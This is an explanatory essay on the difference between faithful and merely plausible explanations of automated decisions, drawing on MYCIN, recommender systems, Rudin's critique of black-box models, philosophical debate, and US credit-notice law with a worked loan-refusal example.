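# Faithful and merely persuasive explanations of automated decisions

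## What it means for an explanation to reflect a decision

Computer programs help decide who gets a loan, which infection a physician should treat and which film a subscriber sees first. Many also supply an explanation with the result, such as a sentence, a chart or a list of reasons. Readers usually assume that this explanation describes how the decision was made. Sometimes it does, but sometimes a separate program or a copywriter has supplied a sensible reason that played no part in the decision, and nobody can tell the difference from the wording alone. Researchers who study explainable artificial intelligence therefore distinguish between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it correctly names what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing.

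*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) describes two very different cases. One is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, which explained its advice by translating the rules it had followed into English. The other is an imaginary video store that uses rental records to choose films for its customers but cites film critics when it recommends them.

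MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by MYCIN developers Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example: if the organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is round (a coccus), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The .8 measures how firmly the conclusion would hold if both conditions were certain. Every rule was built from a library of only 60 elements, each with a fill-in-the-blank English template, so the program could print any rule as readable text. During a consultation, it also recorded, for each goal, which questions and rules it had tried, which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed.

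In one published consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The reply names the current goal (the category of the organism), lists what the program has already established about the stain, the shape and the need for oxygen, and gives the rule that requires the missing fact. A second WHY moves one step up the chain, to the organism's identity. HOW moves back down the chain. When the physician asks how the program established that the stain is negative, the answer is "You said so", with the number of the question. The explanation reflects the decision because both use the same rules and the same record. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an account from inside the project, the explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in programming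 code, and the group then saw that an English version would be useful to physicians.

The video store's explanation has no such link to its choice. The critics may well have praised the film, but the store would have picked it even if they had panned it, and would presumably have cited something else. Real companies can have motives for giving such explanations. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) mentions the wish to make a system look more advanced or more respectful of privacy than it is.

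### From ratings to a recommendation

The store uses collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on patterns in many people's ratings or choices, without using the content of the items. Its simplest form has three steps.

1. The program builds a profile of the customer: the films she has rented or rated.
2. It looks for people with similar profiles. One common measure, which Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira (2020), in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, give, divides the number of films that both people have seen by the number that at least one of them has seen. If Ann has seen ten films and Ben eight, and they share six, their similarity is 6/12, or 0.5.
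3. It combines the ratings of the most similar people and ranks the films that the customer has not yet seen. In an example from Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, all three of Joe's nearest neighbours liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so it heads his list, and two of them liked *Dune*, which comes next.

A faithful explanation of this procedure costs almost nothing: people similar to you liked this film. The trouble starts with the more accurate methods. Matrix factorization, which did better than neighbour methods in a public competition to predict ratings at Netflix, gives every film *i* a list of numbers *q* and every viewer *u* a list *p* of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted liking is the product of the two lists:

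q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_f p_f

The program adds some averages to this. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe, a critical viewer, gives 0.3 less than other people, which makes 3.9. If the product of Joe's list and *Titanic*'s list were 0.25, the forecast would be 4.15 stars. Such averages account for much of the variation in ratings, so an honest explanation of a high forecast may often be the impersonal one that most people like the film.

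The program adjusts the numbers in the lists until the products come close to the ratings it already has, with a penalty on large values. Nobody chooses the numbers for their meaning. Koren and colleagues could interpret the two strongest factors in the Netflix data. One ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. But they say other factors can be "completely uninterpretable", and Shmaryahu and colleagues think it unlikely that most factors are easy to interpret. The formula also does not determine the numbers uniquely, since rotating the lists of all films and all viewers by the same angle changes each number but leaves every prediction the same.

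A faithful explanation is hard to give here, but a partial one is possible. One way to fit the model is to hold the films' lists of numbers fixed and solve for each viewer's list from her own ratings. Her score for a new film is then exactly the sum of one term for each film she has rated, so it would be correct to tell her which of her past ratings contributed most. This doesn't explain why those ratings have the weights they do, because the weights still come from the unreadable lists.

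### Three questions about one film

Is the stated reason true? Does it support the decision? Did it produce the decision? People tend to run these together, and one recommendation is enough to separate them. Suppose that a program which uses the three-step method suggests *The Bourne Identity* to a woman whose account shows high ratings for James Bond and *Mission: Impossible*. (The film and some of the reasons come from an example by Maes and colleagues.)

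| Stated reason | True? | Supports the choice? | Produced the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a spy thriller, like the Bond films you rated highly." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Much of it takes place in Paris." | Yes | No | No |
| "Like *Casino Royale*, it takes place in Paris." | No | No | No |
| "People whose ratings resemble yours liked it." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It matches the spy films that your son rated on your account." | Yes | No | Yes |

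The spy-thriller reason has the same problem as the video store example. It is a good reason to watch the film, but the program had no information about genre. Maes and colleagues would correct it to say that users who liked action movies with a spy protagonist, such as the Bond films, also liked this one. That wording could still suggest to a reader that the program used genre, so a stricter version would name only the titles.

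Although the remark about Paris is true of the film, it fails in a different way, because nothing suggests that this viewer cares where a film is set. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes such "preference-inconsistent" explanations as a failure that existing measures miss, because work on recommendations from language models often assumes that a true statement about the item is enough justification. The son's ratings did produce the recommendation, but they are a poor reason for his mother to follow it. Knowing about them still helps her, because she can then ignore the suggestion.

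A decision can also be based on false information. If a program that uses genre lists *The Bourne Identity* as a comedy and recommends it for that reason, a faithful explanation has to mention the mistake.

A justification is a reason that supports a decision, whether or not it played any part in making it. A faithful explanation can lack a justification, as the program MYCIN shows. MYCIN could print the rule it had used, but *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that such rules condense models of disease, and that only those models could support them. MYCIN did not contain the models, so a physician had to look elsewhere to learn why a rule was good medicine.

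The plausibility of an explanation depends on its audience. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince people of the model's prediction, regardless of whether the prediction is correct or the explanation faithful, and argues that designing for it raises an ethical problem. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a component that writes explanations after the fact and was trained on explanations written by people. Its explanations offer little besides plausibility. It may learn to imitate human explanations very well, but nothing in its training ties it to the model whose decisions it explains.

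A separate component produces post-hoc explanations after the decision has been made. Shmaryahu and colleagues built a system that works this way. A complex recommender chooses a film, six simple recommenders score it, and the system shows the explanation from a simple recommender if that recommender's score is high enough. They say that these explanations do not reflect the computation behind the recommendation. Some are probably closer to it than others. A statement about similar viewers at least draws on the same ratings the complex model was trained on, whereas a statement about the director draws on data that model was not given.

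But a post-hoc explanation can still be faithful, because "post-hoc" describes only when and how the explanation was produced. If the video store kept a log of the neighbours whose rentals it had used, and a second program turned the log into a sentence a week later, the sentence would be post-hoc and faithful. A readable design doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg recall that researchers treated attention, the weights a language model gives to different words of its input, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. They want "inherently interpretable" models to face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They also reject treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation that people can follow is nearly always an approximation and will be wrong on some inputs, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which cases.

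### Wrong about the film, wrong about the system

Maes and colleagues call an explanation misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive, and they distinguish two kinds of inaccuracy. A factual error misstates something about the world, such as where *Casino Royale* is set. A failure of faithfulness misdescribes how the system works, such as by stating that a program matched films by genre when it used other people's ratings. The remedies differ because a fact-checker with a film encyclopaedia could catch the error of setting *Casino Royale* in Paris but, without access to the program, would miss the one about genre.

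Factual errors are fairly common in generated explanations. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) compares the output of six explanation generators, statement by statement, with reference explanations. As judged by a language model, precision (the share of generated statements that the reference supports) ranged from 4.38% to 32.88%, and recall (the share of the reference that the generated text covers) from 0.27% to 29.86%. These figures are not rates of falsehood, because a true statement can count against a generator if the reference lacks it. Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation reflects how the system made its decision. *FIRE* (2025) traces part of the problem to training the generators to imitate customer reviews. A customer's review of a hotel doesn't explain why a program ranked that hotel first for someone else.

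Readers of this literature should watch the vocabulary, since some authors use "faithful" for text that is merely correct about the item.

### Leaving things out

An explanation of a matrix factorization can be faithful without listing all the numbers, and no usable explanation would list them all. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from logic. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers all of that system ("the whole truth"). Showing a customer only five of the fifteen neighbours whose tastes shaped her list makes the explanation less complete but no less sound. Describing a simpler procedure than the one that ran makes it less sound, even if the simpler procedure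 usually gives the same answer.

An explanation can still mislead by omission. Suppose a distributor has paid the video store to move a film up the list. "People like you rented it" is true and describes something the program did, but it leaves out the payment, without which the customer would have seen a different film. Maes and colleagues allow an explanation to omit inessential details, but not to be framed in a way that gives the user a wrong picture of the system. By that standard, the store can leave out the similarity formula but must mention the payment.

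Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations in a music recommender. The recommender picked artists by finding each listener's fifteen nearest neighbours among some 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, then picked songs using 100 decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no tests). The soundest explanation described these trees. A less sound one described a single tree that imitated them, and the least sound described a single test on one feature, such as loudness. Of 17 participants in four groups, those who got the soundest and most complete explanations achieved three of the four best scores for understanding the system. The three lowest ratings for trust came from the group with the one-feature version, one of whose members could not see why the explanation kept returning to loudness. With four or five people in a group, this is only weak evidence.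 At some point, all 17 participants assumed the recommender had information that it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although each had a complete list of what it used. One woman who had read the list several times still asked whether the computer knew the lyrics.

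## Deciding when an explanation must be faithful

A video store probably does a customer no harm if it gives her a good reason to watch a film that isn't the reason it picked the film. But if a bank refuses her a loan and doesn't give the real reason, she may spend a year paying off a debt that never counted against her. The two explanations can be equally plausible, but the harm depends on what she does with them.

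### Five uses of an explanation

| The listener wants to | What must be true of the explanation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an item | The facts about the item are true and matter to her. They need not have produced the recommendation, as long as nobody presents them as its cause. | She is judging the film, not the program. |
| Predict the system's next decision | It gives the same results as the system on the cases she will meet. It may get there by another route. | She only needs the outcome, though another route can fail when circumstances change. |
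| Find errors | It names the inputs and steps that the system really used, including absurd ones. | A repair has to reach the faulty part. |
| Contest a decision | It names the factors that decided her own case and omits none that would have changed the result. | Rebutting a reason that played no part leaves the real one in place. |
| Assign responsibility | It is faithful about the program and also covers the people: who chose the data and the rule, and who could have overruled the result. | Blame depends on what people did, knew and could have prevented. |

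A person choosing a film has the least need for a faithful explanation. "It is a spy thriller" is useful to her whatever led the store to recommend the film. Faithfulness matters more if she relies on the recommendation itself. If she liked the store's earlier picks, she may expect to enjoy a new one, but a hidden payment from a distributor would undermine that inference even if every statement about the film were true.

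An explanation used only to predict a program's decisions doesn't have to give the program's actual reasons, as long as the predictions are right. Suppose a bank clerk notices that the lending program refuses nearly everybody from one part of town, and starts predicting refusals by address. The program uses only income, but incomes there are low, so her rule usually works. It would wrongly predict a refusal for a high-income family that moved there.

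Finding errors is harder, because they are often in details that a short summary omits. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors, which people enter into a survey. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that if they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one mistake. (If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%.) An explanation that mentions only age and criminal record, because those usually matter most, won't help a defendant whose score is wrong because another answer was mistyped.

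Someone who contests a decision has to know which factors decided her case and roughly how they count. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, describes an applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her in the bank's program. Even if this explanation is faithful, she can't tell whether her ratio was bad enough to justify a refusal. Robbins therefore thinks the explanation should go mainly to the person using the system, such as a loan officer with the expertise to overrule it, though he accepts that applicants sometimes need one too. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues it should go to both, because the officer needs it to make her own decision and the applicant needs it to know whether the decision deserves her trust.

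Even a complete account of the calculation does not settle who is responsible, because it leaves out who chose the training data, who bought the system and who signed the refusal letter. Cheon assigns the duty to make a system explicable to its developers, the managers who order it and the regulators who supervise it. But accountability also requires a faithful account of the calculation. According to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, accountability, unlike mere disclosure, lets people question the logic behind a decision, and they can hardly do that if the stated logic is not the real one.

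### The argument for faithfulness

The case for requiring faithfulness has four premises.

1. People act on the reasons they receive. They look for mistakes in what the explanation names, and they contest what it names.
2. Correcting or contesting a decision works only if it reaches something that produced the decision.
3. An unfaithful explanation names something else, and if it is plausible, the listener has no cause to keep looking.
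4. Anyone who presents it as the reason for the decision gives the listener a false belief about how the decision came about.

An explanation must be faithful if someone will use it to correct or contest a decision, or if the person giving it presents it as an account of what produced the decision.

Suppose the bank's program turned the applicant down because of her address, but the letter cites her debts. She spends a year paying them off, applies again and is turned down again. She never complains about the address, although she would have good grounds to, and the program goes on refusing her neighbours. Because the letter gave a false reason, she has lost that year, and the people most likely to object to the fault don't know about it.

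The second premise needs a qualification. Some appeal bodies review only the stated reasons and overturn the decision if those are bad, whatever actually caused it. The applicant could therefore win by attacking a reason that played no part in the decision. But unless somebody then changes the program, the bank can give another respectable reason for the same refusal.

The fourth premise depends on the wording. A store can avoid deceiving anyone by writing "you might like this because" instead of "we chose this because". The bank can't do this so easily, because the applicant asked for its actual reason for refusing her. The premise also depends on what the speaker knows. A bank that sincerely believes a bad explanation from its software supplier and passes it on misleads its customers without lying to them, but their next application will still fail.

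The bank's letter need not be complete, and could leave out the weights of twenty minor factors.

### Replacing the opaque model

Rudin concludes, more radically, that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions, such as parole or medical treatment, and use models they can read directly. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The supposed explanation of such a model is usually a surrogate, a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

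Rudin argues that a surrogate cannot match the original model everywhere, because then it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are should trust neither model. This argument has limits, because anyone who can run both models on the applicant's file can see whether they agree about her. An explanation of a single decision also doesn't have to imitate the whole model. One recommender, for example, can report which of a viewer's past ratings contributed most to a forecast.

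Her next argument is harder to answer, because it applies even when the two models agree on every case. Most programs that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. In the American data Rudin has worked with, both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", and comparing results would not expose the mistake. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made an error of this kind. They fitted a simple linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. She considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The formula is secret, so outsiders have to argue about it from the scores.

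Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The new name would prevent the deception, since nobody would mistake a trend for the reason for the decision in their own case, but it would not help a defendant contest his score.

Other explanations fail because they leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that mattered to an image classifier. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Each may locate the relevant pixels accurately, but neither explains why those pixels suggest a husky or a flute.

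Secrecy also makes a score hard to combine with other information. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to do that herself. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see that the factor was missing.

Rudin says that people often don't have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on forecasting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable results brought larger gains because they exposed mistakes in the data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. It mentions the California wildfires of 2018, when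 Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's secret model.

Rudin's evidence about accuracy comes mainly from data whose columns have obvious meanings, such as age or number of arrests. Images and text are harder, but she expects that some interpretability is possible there too without losing accuracy. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, favour readable models for critical decisions but note that an equally good simple model can be hard to find and sometimes may not exist.

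A readable model does not always make its reasons obvious either. A decision tree might first check whether an applicant has savings and then, on both branches, refuse anyone who earns less than £20,000. For a low earner with savings, the path through the tree is "has savings, earns less than £20,000, refuse". The savings made no difference, but an applicant who reads the path might think they did. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read off in this way can contain any number of redundant features. It proposes computing a set of facts that guarantees the result but would no longer do so if any fact were removed. A program can do this very quickly for decision trees. Most of Rudin's case still holds, because the method needs a model whose rules can be inspected.

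### Decisions that need no explanation

Robbins rejects the principle, common in ethical guidelines, that artificial intelligence must be explicable. He thinks the requirement should apply to decisions, not to whoever or whatever makes them. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but she can say she doesn't know why she suddenly started to dance. He would not conclude from the first case that children must be explicable in general. Similarly, a bank owes an explanation for refusing a loan whether a clerk or a program made the decision, but nobody is owed one for a move in the board game Go.

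Robbins's more interesting examples involve high stakes but a small role for the program. A program that suspects credit card fraud locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase, so the customer makes the final decision. Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins cites an accuracy of 93%, against 73% for human operators, and says that the program recognizes an arrest 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that if it misses one, the caller is no worse off than she would have been without it.

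That last step is doubtful, and Robbins mentions the difficulty in a footnote. Operators may come to assume that no alarm means no cardiac arrest, and then a missed case does leave somebody worse off. Whether a decision is low-risk depends partly on the habits of the people who work with the program, and those habits can change after it is installed.

His argument about what explanations can't reveal is stronger. A program that sorts moles into harmless and suspicious ones outperformed dermatologists but did badly on dark skin. It did not base its diagnoses on skin colour, so a faithful explanation of a single diagnosis might have looked acceptable. Testing the program on patients with different skin colours would have exposed the fault.

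Robbins's argument limits the duty to explain without permitting false explanations. The card company doesn't have to say why it flagged a purchase, but if it tells the customer that the shop looked suspicious when the real trigger was the time of day, the argument from deception still applies.

Robbins also makes an argument about high-stakes decisions, which he calls a catch-22. An explanation helps a loan officer only if she knows which considerations are acceptable. But if she knows that, a programmer could write those considerations down as ordinary rules, and the bank would not need machine learning. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to state the rules for making it. Most of us can tell whether somebody has recognized a cat on the right basis, or whether a driver braked for a good reason, but no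 one has written down a full set of rules for either skill, which is why people turned to machine learning. Babic and colleagues add that one can know the relevant factors without knowing their weights. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores, and still need a program to find the combination that picks out the best students.

These replies succeed, and Robbins's own example supports them. He imagines an explanation that cites an applicant's height and the skin colour of her neighbours. The loan officer can reject it knowing only that these two factors are irrelevant, without knowing everything that is relevant. Robbins's argument still has some force when nobody knows whether a factor is acceptable. If a diagnostic program cites the exact colour of a patient's eyes, the doctor can't approve or overrule the diagnosis on that basis, though she may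 have found a question for medical research.

### A good reason instead of the real one

Babic and colleagues doubt that people usually want the real reason for a decision. They distinguish between a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, and a normative reason, which counts in favour of the action. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a contagious disease, and he gives blood because the blood service will test him for it, which is less bother than seeing his doctor. This fully explains why he gave blood, but it is a bad reason, because he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

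They argue that surrogate models are meant to give a motivating reason but don't, whereas a justification only has to give a normative one. They compare justification to an appeal, in which the appellate judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether she made legal errors, not what actually motivated her. They see a similar pattern in medicine, where people take paracetamol even though its mechanism is still not fully understood, because they trust the trials and the institutions that approved it. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

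If a patient called Tom asked why a program had put him low in the queue for a kidney, Babic and colleagues would answer in terms of need, the chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life, along with moral limits such as the rule that race must never affect the decision. They would have people work out this answer, because they do not think such moral reasoning should be automated. They also describe a queue that would be hard to justify by its results, in which fifty young, healthy black patients hold the last fifty places, behind fifty older white patients in poor health.

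Part of this justification doesn't need a faithful explanation, because anyone can compare the patients' places with their age and health without looking inside the program. But the rule about race concerns the process. Nobody can truthfully tell Tom that his race played no part without knowing what did, so a justification that appeals to the process depends on a faithful account of it.

Two of the authors' examples lead to the same conclusion. In one, an otherwise fair program for allocating organs cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding a program can destroy trust in it. But a hospital that justified each decision by medical need alone might never discover that the car mattered. In the other, they concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court, which it should not if only the quality of the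 stated reasons counted.

Babic and colleagues also acknowledge that justifications can be used, less respectably, to placate people and make them accept a result. They think misleading people makes a justification worse as a justification. But someone has to be able to detect that it misleads, and when it makes claims about how the decision was made, that requires checking whether those claims are faithful to the actual process.

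### Trusting a good record

Others would rely on how often a system is right, and Buijsman discusses several arguments of this kind. Alex London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century and lithium for half a century without understanding how they work, and that medical theories have sometimes led doctors to harmful treatments. In his view, people should judge programs by their results, as they judge drugs.

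Buijsman replies that a doctor can give reasons for prescribing a drug even if she doesn't know how the drug works. She may not know how lithium works, for example, but she can say that she chose it because it helped people with similar symptoms in trials. A diagnostic program takes over the part of her work for which she would normally give reasons. London could answer that a well-tested program can also be justified by its success in similar cases, and Buijsman admits that his reply does not settle whether we trust doctors for their reasons or for their track record.

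Buijsman's argument is stronger for individual cases. If a program is right about 95 patients in 100, a doctor still doesn't know whether the patient in front of her is among the other five. Software can flag a patient who differs from those in the training data, but she can't tell from the flag whether the program handled the unusual case sensibly. A faithful explanation might help her judge that. If it shows that the diagnosis rests on a pen mark beside the mole, she can ignore the diagnosis. Buijsman says that whether people who understand the reason for a result catch more mistakes is partly an empirical question, which experiments would have to settle.

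Disagreements between a doctor and a program raise a similar problem. Maya Krishnan, another philosopher Buijsman discusses, thinks it is often enough to know which indicators the program uses. For instance, if the program reaches the same diagnosis as the doctor from different indicators, its diagnosis independently supports hers. But Buijsman argues that when they use the same indicators and disagree, the doctor needs to know how the program weighed them before she can decide whether to doubt its diagnosis or her own.

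Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma question whether explanations can ever help. They argue that if a second program explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second, and explaining that one would take a third. Buijsman denies that this regress must go on forever, because some methods make a limited but correct claim, such as which small change to an application would have turned a refusal into an acceptance. Such a claim doesn't make the program transparent, but it can be established without further explanation. The regress is therefore a good reason to check explanations directly rather than give up on them.

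Buijsman answers arguments against requiring explanations, but he acknowledges that he has not given a positive argument for requiring them. In his view, whether to require them depends on the stakes and on how well people can catch mistakes by other means. This fits well with Cheon's view that explicability is a prima facie duty, which holds unless there is a good reason to override it. Much greater accuracy in medical diagnosis could be such a reason, as could an emergency that leaves no time for explanations.

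### How well people know their own reasons

Requiring programs to explain their decisions faithfully may seem to hold them to a higher standard than anyone applies to people. There is considerable evidence that people are poor at explaining their own choices.

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reviews experiments in which researchers influenced people's behaviour and then asked them to explain it. In one, shoppers judged the quality of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices but infer a likely cause, much as an outsider would, so they tend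 to be right when the real cause is also the obvious one. In this report's terms, people give plausible explanations, some of which happen to be faithful.

In experiments on "choice blindness" by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained the choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a detail that only the rejected face had. In a later experiment, participants marked how far they agreed with moral statements, and the experimenters used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of some of them. Many participants then argued for the opposite of the opinion they had given a few minutes earlier.

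These results show that a fluent and sincere explanation does not prove that the speaker made the decision it explains, but they do not show what caused the original choices. The people studied also had little at stake and no record of their thinking, so a judge who has taken notes through a long trial may well do better.

Jonathan Haidt made a related claim about moral judgment in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued that a verdict usually comes from a quick intuition, and that reasoning follows to defend it. In one of his examples, a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. People tend to condemn them at once and then look for a reason. They mention the danger of inbreeding, remember the contraception, try another argument and finally say that they just know it is wrong. In Haidt's model, reasons can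 still change other people's intuitions, and occasionally the speaker's own.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, draw on findings about how opaque human decisions are to argue that critics hold programs to an unrealistic standard. Human lenders rely on hunches and first impressions. They may favour a well-dressed applicant over an unshaven one without knowing it, then invent respectable reasons for the choice. Yet a committee of the British House of Lords wanted to keep programs out of decisions that substantially affect people's lives unless the programs could produce a full and satisfactory explanation. Zerilli and colleagues fear that such rules will exclude deep learning from the fields that could gain most from it.

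They think explanations of programs should have a level of detail similar to that of everyday explanations of people's actions, and should not describe the program's inner machinery. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is a good explanation, and a better one than a description of her neurons. Longer and more technical explanations can even make a decision less clear.

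Zerilli and colleagues give a good reason to leave the machinery out of an explanation, but no reason to replace the deciding factors with others. "Mary is saving for a house" can explain why she stayed at home without mentioning neurons, but it is a false explanation if she stayed at home to avoid a former boyfriend. Likewise, an explanation of a loan refusal can be short and free of mathematics but wrong about which facts counted. An explanation can be faithful about those facts without describing the machinery.

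Their evidence suggests that the reasons people give are often unfaithful even at the everyday level, which raises the harder question of why a program should do better. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes, think that people worry more about programs because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This may well explain the worry, but it cannot show that the worry is unfounded, since someone who overestimates how well they understand judges might still be right to worry about COMPAS.

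Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that programs are as transparent as people, but replies that they are opaque in a more dangerous way. Human thinking is hidden too, but it evolved slowly and is much the same in everyone, so we know roughly which mistakes to expect. Programs change quickly, learn from very different data and may find new ways to discriminate that nobody thinks to look for. If they can also produce plausible reasons afterwards, those reasons will help hide the discrimination. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

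Hill probably exaggerates how uniform people are. Babic and colleagues mention research on "noise", the unexplained variation between human judgments, and a defendant assigned a harsh judge will not find the judge's thinking familiar or reassuring. Zerilli and colleagues also point out that human prejudice is often tied to emotion and resists evidence, whereas a face recognition program that learned mostly from white faces can learn from a better set of pictures. But someone has to notice the fault first, and Hill worries about faults that stay hidden.

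The comparison with people also overlooks how much easier programs are to test. Anyone with access to a program can rerun a case in seconds with only the defendant's race changed, whereas no judge can rehear a case that way with no memory of the first hearing. Courts and employers use juries, panels and rights of appeal to make up for what they cannot find out about human motives, and they reject reasons they discover to be false. People often misreport their reasons, which is an argument for such safeguards, but hardly one for letting a bank give a false reason when it could find the real one by examining its own program.

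## What the law requires of stated reasons

A lender in the United States that refuses an applicant must tell her which factors actually counted against her. The duty comes from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. It discourages lenders from discriminating, because they know they will have to explain a refusal, and it helps applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake. European law has similar duties for automated decisions, and an American court has rejected a government official's stated reason because it did not match the evidence of how he had decided.

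### The refusal letter in American credit law

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't simply cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

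The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, contains the clearest demand for faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

The reasons also have to come from the stage at which the application failed. Some lenders score applications first and then pass the successful ones to a loan officer. If the application fails on its score, the reasons must come from the score, but if it passes and the officer refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the scoring program used some of the same facts. The rule holds people and programs to the same standard here, which is relevant to Zerilli and colleagues'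 charge of a double standard.

The rule is strict about the accuracy of stated reasons (what Kulesza and colleagues call soundness) but fairly relaxed about their detail (completeness). A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the letter can list "length of residence" without saying that she has lived at her address too briefly. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

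### One refused loan

Suppose that a lender adds up points for five factors and approves anyone who gets at least 200. An applicant gets 160. (The lender and all the numbers are imaginary.)

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants at or just above 200 | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 10 | 50 | 40 | 52 | 42 |
| Income | 38 | 45 | 7 | 47 | 9 |
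| Payment history | 62 | 60 | none | 75 | 13 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 30 | 30 | none | 33 | 3 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 17 | none | 19 | none |
| Total | 160 | 202 | | 226 | |

The clerk who writes the letter uses the first sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The form lists 23 reasons with boxes to tick, and a line marked "Other". The listed reasons include "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" but not the applicant's occupation. Her income is low for the loan she wants, so the clerk ticks only the income box.

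The reason is true and plausible, and it would support a refusal, but it did not produce this one. If she moved into the highest income bracket, which is worth 60 points, her total would rise only to 182 and the lender would refuse her again. With the same income and an occupation worth the average 50 points, she would reach 200 and get the loan.

The letter therefore breaks the rule. The CFPB states in the appendix that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest factor on the form if it used a different one. A lender that counts only references from banks, for example, has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would cover references it ignores. In this case, the clerk should have written "type of occupation" on the blank line. (Another sample letter in the same appendix includes those very words.)

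The two averages in the table correspond to two methods that the CFPB accepts for selecting reasons. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below applicants in general. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Occupation comes first under both methods, but the second reason is income under the first method and payment history under the second. Payment history would be an odd reason for refusing her, since hers is slightly better than that of the people who barely passed. Even in a points system that anyone could check by hand, the "principal reasons" depend on which method the lender uses.

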